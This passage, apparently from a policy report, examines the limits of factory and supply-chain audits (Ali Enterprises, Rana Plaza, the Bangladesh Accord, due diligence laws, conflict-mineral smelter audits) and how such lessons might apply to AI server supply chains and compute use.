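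Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that the non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI) launched in 1997. A press report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* says the standard covers nine areas, including health and safety. So the danger that killed these workers, unlike the one at Rana Plaza, was within the audit's scope. Yet the windows were barred, and a federal inquiry found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor, and an illegal wooden mezzanine that burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

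The factory's inspectors were several steps removed from the organisation whose standard they were applying. SAI writes the SA8000 standard but does not inspect factories. A related body, SAAS, accredits the companies that issue certificates, which included the Italian firm RINA. RINA subcontracted the factory visit to RI&CA, a company SAAS had not accredited. The Clean Clothes Campaign says RI&CA had an unusually high approval rate in Pakistan. Oversight of the auditors had therefore also stopped at the main supplier, RINA, and did not reach the company that visited the factory. SAI's board later banned such subcontracting in Pakistan.

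RINA maintains that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited, and that photographs taken after the fire showed conditions very different from those two months earlier. KiK, the German discount chain that was the factory's main buyer, makes a similar claim about its own audits. Its *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says an independent firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings were left.

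The workers' accounts suggest how the factory could have satisfied its auditors. One man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only when auditors visited. Other survivors recalled that they had to lie to auditors or lose their jobs. Managers can rent extinguishers and unlock doors for a day, but an illegal floor and unregistered workers are much harder to hide. An auditor who compared the 268 registered employees with the number of people at the sewing machines would have had good reason to doubt the factory's other records.

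Outsiders could not find out what the auditors had examined. When labour groups asked for the audit reports and a list of the factory's buyers, the organisations involved refused, citing confidentiality.

### When the work moves to another factory

Both of these audits took place at the site of the disaster. A few months before the Rana Plaza collapse, a fire killed more than 100 workers at Tazreen Fashion, a factory on the outskirts of Dhaka. Some of the goods in the building were part of an order that a large American retailer had placed with a different, authorised factory, and the supplier had moved the work without permission. Even the best audit of the authorised factory would not have protected the people sewing the clothes.

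In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021) used order records shared by an Asian middleman to measure how often this happens. The middleman matched clothing buyers, mostly lesser-known North American brands, with factories in several countries. It kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection, and its staff checked the quality of each order wherever it was being made. After Rana Plaza, the staff also began to note whether that place was on the list. The middleman did not tell suppliers about this or punish anyone, so suppliers kept telling the quality inspectors where the work was.

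Between October 2013 and May 2014 it handled 32,477 orders at 226 factories, and the factories sent 36.4 per cent of these orders to places that were not on the list. Of the factories, 128 sent out none of their orders, 72 sent out some and 26 sent out all of them. A social audit of one of those 26 would have examined the working conditions of people who made none of these buyers' clothes. Factories in China, Cambodia and Vietnam sent out about half of their orders, but those in Bangladesh sent out only 0.15 per cent, perhaps because of the scrutiny that followed the collapse.

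An unlisted factory isn't necessarily dangerous, and Caro and colleagues don't generalise from one middleman to the whole industry. Still, the evidence is unusually trustworthy for data on a practice that people normally hide.

The usual explanation for unauthorised subcontracting is commercial pressure. Suppose a factory's sewing lines are already full when a buyer offers another order. If the manager refuses it, the buyer may not come back, so the manager accepts and sends some of the work to another workshop. If the buyer is also paying less than usual, the manager needs a cheaper workshop, and some are cheaper because they skimp on wages or fire exits. The shirts then arrive from the authorised supplier, on time and at the agreed price. SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry* (2015), a fact sheet from a Dutch research centre, attributes the growth of unauthorised subcontracting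 in Bangladesh, Brazil and Cambodia to low prices, fast delivery and unstable trading relationships.

The order data support this account on price, but the effect is modest. When a buyer paid 25 per cent less than the factory's usual price for that type of garment, the chance of unauthorised subcontracting rose by about 3.3 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the average rate. The factory's handling of its previous order mattered far more. If it had subcontracted that order without authorisation, it was about 31 percentage points more likely to do the same with the next. Full order books could explain this, since the factory would be equally busy when two orders arrived close together, but the manager may also have decided on both at once.

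Orders with longer lead times were more likely to go to unlisted factories, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Caro and colleagues suggest this is because long lead times are typical of plain garments, which small workshops can sew, while fashionable ones need more skill. But only 5 per cent of the orders had lead times of six weeks or less, so the study is a weak test of what happens to rushed orders. A survey they cite suggests that tight deadlines do encourage subcontracting. Most of the suppliers surveyed thought 30 to 50 per cent of their orders came with too little time, and 31 per cent turned to subcontracting.

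Their paper's title asks whether brands can claim ignorance, and the answer is mostly no. A simple statistical model used each factory's record of subcontracting and the price, size and timing of an order to predict whether the factory would send the order out, and it was right for more than 82 per cent of later orders. Without the factory's record, the order details were of little use, with accuracy as low as 51 per cent in one test. A buyer who wants to extend an audit to hidden sites should therefore start with the factories that have used them before.

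The buyer also needs to avoid giving suppliers a reason to hide their subcontractors. The middleman got honest answers because it attached no penalty to them. In theoretical work that Caro and colleagues discuss, Plambeck and Taylor show that when a supplier can easily hide its subcontractors, more auditing may lead it to put more effort into hiding them instead of keeping the work in-house. A maker of server cables could respond to an audit this way, as could a chip reseller with something to hide.

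### How many factories lay outside the inspections

After the Rana Plaza collapse, foreign brands set up two large programmes in Bangladesh, the Accord and the Alliance, to inspect factories for fire and building safety. In *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, a report from New York University's Stern business school, Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015) tried to count the factories these programmes did not reach. They combined lists from the government, two trade associations and the two programmes. After removing duplicates, they had 7,179 factories, of which the Accord and the Alliance covered 27 per cent.

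Official lists leave out factories that never registered, so eight surveyors also spent three days walking every street in two districts of Dhaka. They found 479 garment businesses, of which 32 per cent were informal subcontractors, which did export work for other factories but belonged to no trade association and held no export permit. The subcontractors were small, averaging 55 workers. The surveyors did not ask about working conditions, but some of the surveyors mentioned seeing what looked like child workers. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly knew of no inspections of such factories.

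Anner and Bair (2016) checked the list in *The Bulk of the Iceberg* and concluded that it had at least 2,000 factories too many. Some appeared twice under different spellings, and others probably made clothes only for sale in Bangladesh. Many had probably closed, since the trade associations seldom removed old members, and the list of current exporters still included the five factories destroyed at Rana Plaza. A data-entry mistake had also added more than 335,000 workers to the total.

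| | Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly | Anner and Bair |
|---|---|---|
| Export factories | 7,179 | At least 2,000 fewer |
| Garment workers | 5.1 million | 3.85 million |
| Workers covered by the Accord and the Alliance | 2.3 million (45 per cent) | 2.75 million (71 per cent) |
| Workers covered when government inspections are added | Not estimated | 3.43 million (89 per cent) |

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2016) disputed many of these criticisms in a public letter, but the critics have the stronger case on the length of the list. They also calculate that informal factories employ less than 2 per cent of the people making clothes for export, because these factories are so small.

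The two sides disagree less about the informal factories than their titles suggest. Both accept that such places exist and that the inspection programmes missed them. If the aim is to protect as many workers as possible, Anner and Bair's figures favour inspecting the large factories thoroughly. If the aim is to find the worst conditions, 2 per cent of the workforce could matter a great deal, but nobody has measured conditions there well enough to know. (The 32 per cent is also compatible with the tiny Bangladeshi figure from the order data, because the surveyors counted every workshop, however small, while Caro and colleagues counted one middleman's orders.)

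### Who draws the boundary

LeBaron and Lister (2015) argue in *Benchmarking Global Supply Chains* that gaps like these benefit the companies paying for the audits. From interviews about retail supply chains, they conclude that retailers audit only small portions of their chains and leave out the portions where abuse is most likely. Retailers can then publish the results from the audited portions. As the public and governments come to trust these results, the audits hide problems in the rest of the chain and make the retailers' records look acceptable.

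Rana Plaza fits the argument quite well, since a buyer chose the basic audit when a better one was on offer. A commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* adds that decisions about scope are often treated as technical details of audit design, and that audits generally exclude subcontracting factories. It contrasts the audits with terms such as price and delivery date, which buyers write into enforceable contracts.

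Audits can also be narrow for more innocent reasons. A buyer can't send auditors to a workshop it doesn't know about, and people tend to add a danger to a checklist only after it has killed someone. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*, the Accord started a pilot to include boilers in its inspections after an explosion at Multifabs, a Bangladeshi factory, showed that existing inspections did not cover them adequately. The earlier gap looks more like a lack of foresight than self-interest. Buyers have less excuse for not knowing about hidden subcontracting, now that a simple model can predict most of it from records a middleman already keeps.

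Defenders of audits reply that buyers' checks do improve conditions in the factories they reach. The best evidence comes from *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), an experiment with 84 Bangladeshi garment factories. Foreign clothing companies enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at a randomly selected group of the factories. Compliance with the law and measured safety both rose in that group, though the gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. Enforcement by a buyer that follows up is more demanding than an ordinary audit, so the result does not show that a yearly visit with a checklist works.

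The experiment's results are compatible with LeBaron and Lister's argument, because the experiment included only factories the buyers already knew. The harder disagreement is over what would happen without the audits. A partial private scheme may do more harm than good if governments would otherwise inspect more factories themselves. If they would not, the scheme's partial benefits are worth having, as long as nobody assumes it covers the whole chain.

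### What a wider scope would not have cured

In the earlier formula for combining audits, a wider scope raises *s*, the share of the harm within the auditors' reach, but not *d*, their chance of detecting it. Auditors still miss things when they lack skill, and they leave things out when they depend on the company they are auditing.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looked for signs of both in nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when their team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, when one of them had audited the factory before, or when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. The researchers had only the auditors' reports, so they could not check how many violations each factory really had.

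A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did have an independent check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that were legally required to have pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to some plants unannounced to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

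Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because most of the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

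Based on these figures, if Gujarat had extended its audits to another 100 similar plants without those changes, about 59 of the plants would have been over the particle limit. Auditors would have reported only seven as over it, and at least 52 polluting plants would have received a clean report.

Changing how auditors are paid and assigned is easier than changing what a labour audit has to examine. Engineers can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney again, but a frightened worker may give two auditors the same false answer. Unannounced return visits would still have been a good test of Ali Enterprises, if the fire extinguishers really did appear only on audit days. They would have helped less at Rana Plaza. An independent auditor paid from a central fund might have been readier to report the child labour that ECCHR says TÜV's auditors missed at Phantom Apparel, a factory there,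 but would still not have been told to examine the building's structure.

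## Why did some labour schemes extend to the buyers?

A factory audit, however thorough, examines only the factory, but the buyer's decisions may partly cause what the auditor finds there. These decisions, which labour researchers call purchasing practices, include how much to pay, how long to allow and whether to change an order after work has begun. After the Rana Plaza collapse, unions got more than 200 clothing companies to sign a contract that bound them as buyers. Lawmakers in Germany, the European Union and the United States have since given buyers legal duties as well.

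### How an order can cause a violation

Suppose the 40 workers at our cable factory each have a 48-hour week, or 1,920 hours between them. The server maker places an order that needs 9,600 hours, or five weeks, and wants it in four. Everyone has to work 60 hours a week, the most that many codes of conduct allow. Then the server maker changes the connector, and redoing the finished cables takes another 480 hours, which raises the average week to 63 hours. An auditor at the factory would record excessive overtime and tell the manager to stop it. Only the dates in the order file would show that the server maker had made the overtime hard to avoid.

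A low price can do similar damage. If it doesn't cover materials, power and wages, the manager must take a loss or cut costs, and wages are easier to cut than the cost of materials. Although the manager could still refuse the order, a buyer that seemed only to be linked to the harm may, in the United Nations' terms, have contributed to it.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, surveyed 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries about these pressures in 2016. *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains* (Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro, 2017) presents the results. In the previous year, 39 per cent of suppliers had accepted orders priced below the cost of production, including 52 per cent in textiles and clothing. Most of the suppliers that accepted such orders hoped to secure future ones, and about a third said the buyer had put pressure on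 them. Only 17 per cent of all suppliers had enough time for nearly all their orders, and 59 per cent said that short deadlines led to extra overtime. Among makers of computers and electronics, 46 per cent always used overtime to get through busy periods. Buyers expected 93 per cent of suppliers to follow a code of conduct, but shared the cost of audits with only 17 per cent of those.

Anner (2019), in *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains*, surveyed 223 Bangladeshi factories. Between 2011 and 2016 the average price of a garment leaving these factories fell from $5.03 to $4.64, and the average time allowed for an order fell from 93 days to 86. Twenty-six per cent of the factories said buyers "often" changed specifications after production had started, and another 55 per cent said they "sometimes" did. A later study by Anner, summarised in *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global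 Supply Chains* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, found that suppliers in India responded to such pressure with higher hourly quotas, more overtime and more outsourcing to unregistered factories.

Buyers seldom pay more when the law raises wages. Bangladesh increased its minimum wage for garment workers by 77 per cent in December 2013, and 87 per cent of the factories in Anner's survey said their buyers did not raise prices in response. The dispute over who pays returned in November 2026, when a government board awarded a 36 per cent increase. According to Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain*, factory owners expect this to add 5 to 15 cents to the cost of a garment, and one said he could not make the brands pay it.

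These figures are good evidence of pressure on suppliers but weaker evidence that the pressure causes abuse. Only 3.5 per cent of the suppliers in the ILO's pool replied, and suppliers have a reason to blame their customers. Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro found that hourly wages were 11 per cent lower where buyers imposed prices below cost, after allowing for sector, size and country. But a badly run factory might pay poorly and also have to accept poor terms, in which case better terms would not raise its wages.

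Anner's price comparison starts in 2011, when cotton was exceptionally expensive, so part of the fall in prices may reflect cheaper cloth. His comparison for later years is more convincing, because cotton prices rose by 22 per cent from 2015 to 2017 while the price of Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 10 per cent. The Asian middleman's order records are better evidence about cause, and in those records a low price had only a modest effect on subcontracting.

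This is enough to justify an audit planner asking the buyer for its order dates, price changes and late alterations, which take little effort to collect. Pressure from the buyer doesn't excuse the factory, since many suppliers under the same pressure presumably don't confiscate workers' passports.

### What the Accord required of buyers

Unions and campaigners had offered brands a binding safety agreement before the Rana Plaza building collapsed. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, the American retailer Gap negotiated over it during 2011, then announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead. The successor to that agreement, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), is dated less than three weeks after the collapse. Its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the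 International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015 the number of brands had risen to 220.

A company first had to give the Accord's steering committee the names of all its suppliers in Bangladesh, including subcontractors. The committee published a single combined list that did not show which brand used which factory. The company also sorted its factories into three "tiers", mainly by their importance to its business rather than their distance along the supply chain. Tiers 1 and 2 together had to make up at least about 65 per cent of its volume in Bangladesh. Factories with small or occasional orders went into Tier 3 and received a limited first inspection, with fuller treatment if they proved to be high-risk.

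An independent chief inspector directed the checks on structural, fire and electrical safety. Companies and unions held equal numbers of seats on the steering committee that appointed the inspector, and the ILO provided a neutral chair. The committee could not interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. The inspector had to finish each report within two weeks, share it with the factory and its workers' representatives, and publish it within six weeks, along with any repair plan. At Ali Enterprises, by contrast, labour groups could not get the audit reports even after the fire.

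When the inspector ordered repairs, the brand had to make the factory carry them out on a fixed schedule. If the factory closed for the work, the brand had to require it to keep its workers employed and paid for up to six months. Workers could refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed to be unsafe. If a factory would not cooperate, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

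The brands' financial promises were less definite. They funded the inspections and training in proportion to the volume they bought, up to $500,000 each a year. For repairs, they promised only to negotiate terms that made the work "financially feasible" for Tier 1 and Tier 2 factories, or to help in other ways, such as loans or direct payment. They also agreed to keep their orders from these factories at previous volumes for at least two years, if this was commercially viable. This commitment matters because managers have little reason to spend money on safety improvements such as fire doors if they expect to lose the customer.

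A complaint that a brand had broken its promises went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the losing party's home country. Appeals went to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. The two global unions brought cases there against two brands in 2016, and both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million. The victims who sued Loblaw in Ontario had failed because the judge found that the company did not control the factory. Under the Accord, the unions only had to show that a brand had broken its own promises.

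### What the Accord achieved, and what it left out

The Accord covered only factories that sewed for its signatories. As an agreement about garment factories, it generally left out the separate mills that spun the yarn and wove the cloth. The published list was meant to include subcontractors, but a brand can't report a workshop that its supplier has hidden. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Broken Partnership* (2024) adds that many brands buy through intermediaries, which can limit what they know about the factories that supply them. About a quarter of the factories in Anner's survey sold through intermediaries. The Accord's inspectors also did not check wages or working hours.

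Within that boundary, the inspectors found many faults that earlier audits had missed or ignored. By April 2019, Anner reports, they had recorded about 22,000 structural, 47,000 fire-safety and 73,000 electrical violations. TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* puts the total at almost 294,000 findings by August 2026, from more than 76,000 inspections, with average progress on repairs at 81 per cent. These counts of faults and repairs can't show how many deaths the programme prevented. The average may also conceal factories that have fixed the cheap faults and postponed the expensive ones. Still, a brand can now look up whether a particular factory has fire doors.

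The promise on prices seems to have achieved less. Anner found that the price paid to Bangladeshi factories fell by 13 per cent after Rana Plaza, as Apparel Insider reported, just as the factories had to pay for repairs. This figure combines the Accord's members with other buyers, so it can't show that members broke their word, but there is little sign that the promise raised prices in general. An arbitrator would also find "financially feasible" much harder to apply than a deadline for a fire door.

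The Accord has outlived its original five-year term. Since 2020, a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has run the inspections. In September 2026 the International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed the current framework agreement, more than any earlier version. The Bangladeshi part covers 1,759 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to TexTalks, but is due to expire on 31 December 2026. After a gas-cylinder explosion at a Bangladeshi factory in September, the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledged that hundreds of factories had not finished their repairs, and said that the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal. A sister agreement for Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises fire occurred, took effect in 2023 and has already been renewed, though IndustriALL, one of the two global unions, reports that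 four brands sourcing there, including Hugo Boss, do not intend to sign.

### The Fair Food Program

A similar scheme had started earlier on American tomato farms. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, spent years persuading restaurant and supermarket chains to sign contracts with it. Its Fair Food Program spread across most of the state's tomato industry from 2011. Supporters call such schemes worker-driven social responsibility, because workers' organisations help write the rules and can enforce them against the buyers.

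Unlike the Accord, the programme has each participating buyer pay a small premium on every pound of tomatoes, which the grower passes directly to the workers in their wages. The buyer also agrees to stop purchasing from any grower that the programme suspends. This threat is unusually strong because ripe tomatoes won't keep while a grower looks for another customer. A separate body audits the farms, interviews a large share of the workers and runs a 24-hour complaints line, so workers can report abuses that begin after the auditors have left.

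Anner credits the programme with adequate wages for thousands of farmworkers, but his source is an article by Asbed, a founder of the coalition, and Hitov, its lawyer. They know the programme well, but a comparison with similar farms outside it, by someone with no stake in the result, would be stronger evidence. The programme's effect also depends on which buyers join. The hamburger chain Wendy's has long refused, and a farm that sells only to buyers outside the programme risks no sales by ignoring its rules.

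### Where three laws draw the boundary

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, while a law can also bind companies that haven't signed. The law's drafters still have to decide how far along the supply chain a company's duties should extend.

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, in force since 2023, requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany to analyse the risks in their own business and at their direct suppliers every year. They must examine an indirect supplier only if they have "substantiated knowledge", meaning factual indications that a violation there is possible. This spares companies from investigating thousands of distant factories, but a company that hears of no possible violations has to do little about its indirect suppliers. The act partly compensates by requiring a complaints procedure that workers at indirect suppliers can use. It also covers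 the buyer's own conduct by requiring companies to adopt suitable purchasing practices. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and reserve fines for serious breaches, while keeping the main due diligence duties.

The European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026 through the Omnibus I package. The amended rules will apply from July 2029, and only to very large companies. Companies based in the EU are covered if they have more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The European Commission had proposed a boundary like Germany's, under which companies would usually look no further than their direct partners, but lawmakers decided that a company must survey its whole chain, using information it can reasonably obtain. It must then investigate in depth where harm is most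 likely and most severe. If several areas are equally risky, it may begin with its direct partners. It may have to change its own purchasing practices as one of the remedies.

The directive covers much less on the customers' side. It covers the distribution, transport and storage of a company's product only when business partners do this for the company or on its behalf. It also excludes goods under EU export control once the authorities have authorised the export. If a European server maker got this authorisation for the 200 servers, it would have no duty under the directive to check how its distributor handled them afterwards. The exclusion avoids duplicating the work of export officials, but it takes effect just when diversion becomes possible. It would not apply to a chip that only American rules control, but even then the directive would not require anyone to ask what the final customer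 did with the server, or who rented computing power from the host.

The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act applies at every stage of the supply chain. Since June 2022, customs officers have had to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, and to block those goods, even if only a minor input came from either source. To overcome the presumption, the importer needs "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour. It can instead show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or the listed companies, which may mean tracing them back to the raw material.

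An ordinary factory audit is unlikely to provide such evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that five auditing firms, including Bureau Veritas and RINA, would stop labour audits in Xinjiang, where workers could not speak freely. An importer that doesn't know where its copper came from may have nothing further to do under the German act, but may lose the shipment under the American one. The drawback of the American act is that manufacturers can keep two supply lines, sending traceable goods to the United States and the rest elsewhere.

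The table shows how the three laws apply to our server, assuming that the buyer is large enough for the European rules to cover it and imports the server into the United States.

| What the buyer might have to examine | German act | EU directive, as amended | US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passports held at the cable factory | Yes if it buys the cables directly, otherwise on substantiated knowledge | Yes if its survey points to cable-making as a severe risk | No, unless the factory is in Xinjiang or on the list |
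| Copper from Xinjiang in the cables | On substantiated knowledge | Yes if its survey points to copper as a severe risk | Yes, or the server may not enter the country |
| The compute reseller's prohibited customer | No | No | No |

(An older American law bans goods made with forced labour anywhere, so it could apply to the cable factory, but there customs officers need evidence before they can stop a shipment.)

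### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The comparison with clothing holds for harm in production wherever a large customer can set the terms. Anner cites 2011 figures that put Apple's gross profit margin at 40 per cent and that of Foxconn, which assembled its products, at 2 per cent. A cloud company that orders thousands of servers probably has similar power over the firms that assemble them and make their cables, so an audit of those firms should include the cloud company's orders. The cloud company has far less power over TSMC, because it could hardly threaten to switch suppliers.

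When the harm comes from how computing power is used, the buyer may be the wrongdoer. The Accord relied on brands that sold to the public and had reputations to protect, whereas a prohibited customer hides its identity and would be unlikely to pay for inspectors to look for it. Chip suppliers and hosts can refuse to serve such a customer, so a similar agreement would have to bind them. Each would promise to open its customer records to a common inspector and to stop serving any customer the inspector found to be prohibited. The Accord's rules on arbitration and the inspector's independence could be copied almost unchanged.

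Its complaints process would be much harder to copy, because it relies on workers reporting visible dangers to themselves, such as a crack in the wall beside a sewing-machine operator. Data-centre staff cannot tell an illicit rental from any other and are not harmed by it, so the inspector would have to find it in the hosts' records.

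## How far up the chip supply chain should an audit go?

The American forced-labour law may require an importer to trace the copper in a server back to the raw material, but few companies could do that for every metal in every part. As a compromise, the minerals trade audits smelters and refiners closely and holds them responsible for the mines, while the electronics industry audits its factories separately. For harm caused by how chips are used, the foundry is the first company in the supply chain with a realistic chance of noticing that a chip's real customer is prohibited, and American rules have required foundries to check for this since 2025.

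### Why mineral audits concentrate on smelters

In the 2000s, armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo raised money by taxing or controlling mines. The US Congress responded in 2010 with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It applies to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. These companies must ask each year whether those minerals came from Congo or one of its nine neighbours. A company with reason to think they did must investigate the source and publish a report, but it may keep using the minerals.

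A chip designer buys no ore and may never have dealt with a smelter, so it asks its suppliers, in a standard spreadsheet, which smelters they use. They pass the spreadsheet to their own suppliers, and the names come back along the chain. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, keeps a list of smelters that have passed its audit, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, and the designer checks the names against it. If a smelter is missing from the list, the designer can press it to join or ask suppliers to stop buying from it. The designer describes these steps in its SEC filing.

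In the audit, an outside assessor visits the smelter, reads its purchase records, and checks how it identifies risky regions and vets the traders who sell to it. For ore from a high-risk region, the smelter needs papers that trace the ore back to the mine. The assessor also compares the weight of metal in the ore the smelter bought with the weight of metal it sold. If the papers show purchases of ore containing 60 tonnes of tin, but the smelter sold 75 tonnes and its stocks didn't change, then at least 15 tonnes came from ore without papers.

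Companies name roughly 300 or more smelters and refiners of the four metals in their filings, and in recent years a little over 200 of these have held a pass at any one time. Gold refiners are the largest group among the plants with a pass, and they also make up many of those without one. These few hundred plants are the control point between a far larger number of mines and manufacturers.

In the spreadsheet, suppliers usually name every smelter used for any of their products, so a designer may end up with 200 names and no way to tell which one produced the tin in a particular server.

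### What reviews of the mineral rules found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the filings repeatedly. Its *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) covered the first round of filings, from 1,321 companies. About two-thirds of the companies could not determine which country their minerals came from. About 4 per cent knew that their minerals came from the region, but could not say whether armed groups had profited. By 2017, according to a later GAO review, about half of the companies could say whether their minerals came from the region, but that share had stopped rising.

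In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) studied the first conflict-minerals filings and found that only about 1 per cent of companies could confidently certify their products as conflict-free. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to do so, which suggests that certification would be hard for servers, which have thousands of parts. Companies also have little reason to try, because after a 2014 court ruling the SEC's staff required an outside audit of the report only from companies that chose to call their products "conflict-free".

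The GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and some evidence that violence had spread, especially around small, informal gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals. Given these findings, even a chip company with a perfect list of smelters should not claim to have made anyone in Congo safer. The findings don't prove that smelter audits fail at their own task, since the war has causes that tracking purchases can't remove, and ore that audited smelters refuse can go to others.

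Evidence about the paperwork is more damaging to the audits. The campaign group Global Witness reported in *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022) that ore from unapproved mines, some controlled by armed groups, was entering ITSCI, a scheme that tags sacks of ore so that buyers can trace them. ITSCI rejected the findings, but the Responsible Minerals Initiative stopped recognising the scheme later that year. An assessor at a smelter thousands of kilometres away sees a genuine tag and a matching document, and cannot tell from them that the ore came from a different mine. In 2018, the OECD had assessed five industry programmes and judged that their written standards followed its guidance more closely than their practice did.

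In the earlier formula, *s* is high for smelters because so much ore passes through them, but *d* depends on the honesty of people at the mine. A smelter audit is a good way to find undocumented ore, but finding falsely documented ore requires visits further up the chain. An assessor who picks some of those visits at random will learn more than one who goes only where the smelter suggests.

### How electronics audits choose their factories

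Smelter audits don't cover the people who assemble servers. To check those workers' conditions, many large electronics companies rely on the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry association founded in 2004. Its code of conduct generally limits the working week to 60 hours and forbids employers to keep workers' passports or make them pay for their own recruitment. Auditors from approved firms spend several days at a site inspecting the buildings, reading the payroll and interviewing a sample of workers.

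A member first sends questionnaires to its own factories and its main direct suppliers, conventionally those that together receive about 80 per cent of its spending. Each site then gets a risk score based on its answers and the risks of its country and type of work. The alliance expects its most committed members to have a share of the high-risk sites audited. Factories can show the same report to several customers, which reduces the burden of repeated audits.

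Selecting suppliers by spending would probably miss our cable factory, because most of the cost of an AI server is in its processors and memory. If those take 80 per cent of the server maker's budget, its list of main suppliers is complete without any cable factories. The code requires members to make their suppliers apply it too, but that requirement has little effect if nobody checks.

Forced labour at such factories is well documented. For *Forced Labor in the Production of Electronic Goods in Malaysia* (2014), the labour-rights organisation Verité interviewed 501 electronics workers and classed 28 per cent of them, and 32 per cent of the foreign workers, as victims of forced labour. Recruitment debts were a common cause, and most foreign workers did not hold their own passports. The alliance banned recruitment fees in 2015. When an audit is looking for forced labour, the number of migrant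 workers at a site and how they were recruited are much better reasons to visit than the size of its invoices.

### Does mining belong in an audit of AI?

In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) give the fullest explanation of why all of this should concern an AI audit. They use "assurance" to mean audits, impact assessments, certificates and other ways of providing evidence that an AI system is legal, ethical and technically robust. They argue that assurance currently focuses mainly on harm to individuals once a system is in use, such as a biased decision. A system can therefore be labelled "ethical" even if its makers relied on exploited miners or underpaid data workers.

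Thomas and colleagues arrange the harms in a grid by who suffers (a person, a group or a whole society) and by stage (extracting resources, processing them, or deploying the system). Exploited labour appears at every stage. Pollution and the emissions from training a model harm society as a whole at the processing stage, and few AI audits look for either. They add that tools for "trustworthy AI" often promise transparency about an algorithm while ignoring where its materials, labour and energy come from.

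Their best-known example is cobalt. Congo mines over 70 per cent of the world's supply, and they cite an estimate that more than 40,000 of the workers are children, some as young as six. The figure is terrible, but cobalt is a rather poor example for an audit of computing power, because most of it goes into batteries and chips use very little. Section 1502 doesn't cover it either. Tin and tantalum would have been more direct examples, since every server contains them. Their other main example is data labelling, in which workers, notably in Kenya, sort and rate the material used to train models. Labelling is as much a part of making AI as the hardware is, but the contracts are with the developer, so an auditor who starts from the chip won't find them.

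Thomas and colleagues argue that because AI shares supply-chain harms with other industries, AI assurance should join the systems those industries have built, learn from them and adapt them. They anticipate the objection that supply-chain assurance is important but separate from AI assurance, since laptops and search engines depend on the same mines and factories, and call such objections "not incorrect but misguided". They also argue that AI has made some old harms worse and added new ones, for instance by taking personal data and creative work on a much larger scale.

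The reply answers the view that nobody is responsible for a shared harm. It doesn't settle how much an AI company should spend, and there the objection is still partly right, because makers of phones, cars and laptops already pay for audits of the same smelters. A second auditor checking the same records at the same smelter would mostly find what the first one found. A cloud company would do better to read the existing smelter reports critically, ask what share of its suppliers' smelters has passed, and pay for new audits where other industries have no reason to look, such as the smaller factories that make parts only for AI servers.

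Thomas and colleagues recommend something similar. They want AI assurance to be part of a company's wider supply-chain checks. They also concede that industry-run schemes cannot deal with these harms alone, and the mineral and garment schemes are good evidence for that.

### What a foundry can see

Auditing a tin smelter does not help address harm from the use of chips, because nothing about the tin shows who will eventually use it. The foundry is the first company that might notice a prohibited customer, because it receives the chip design.

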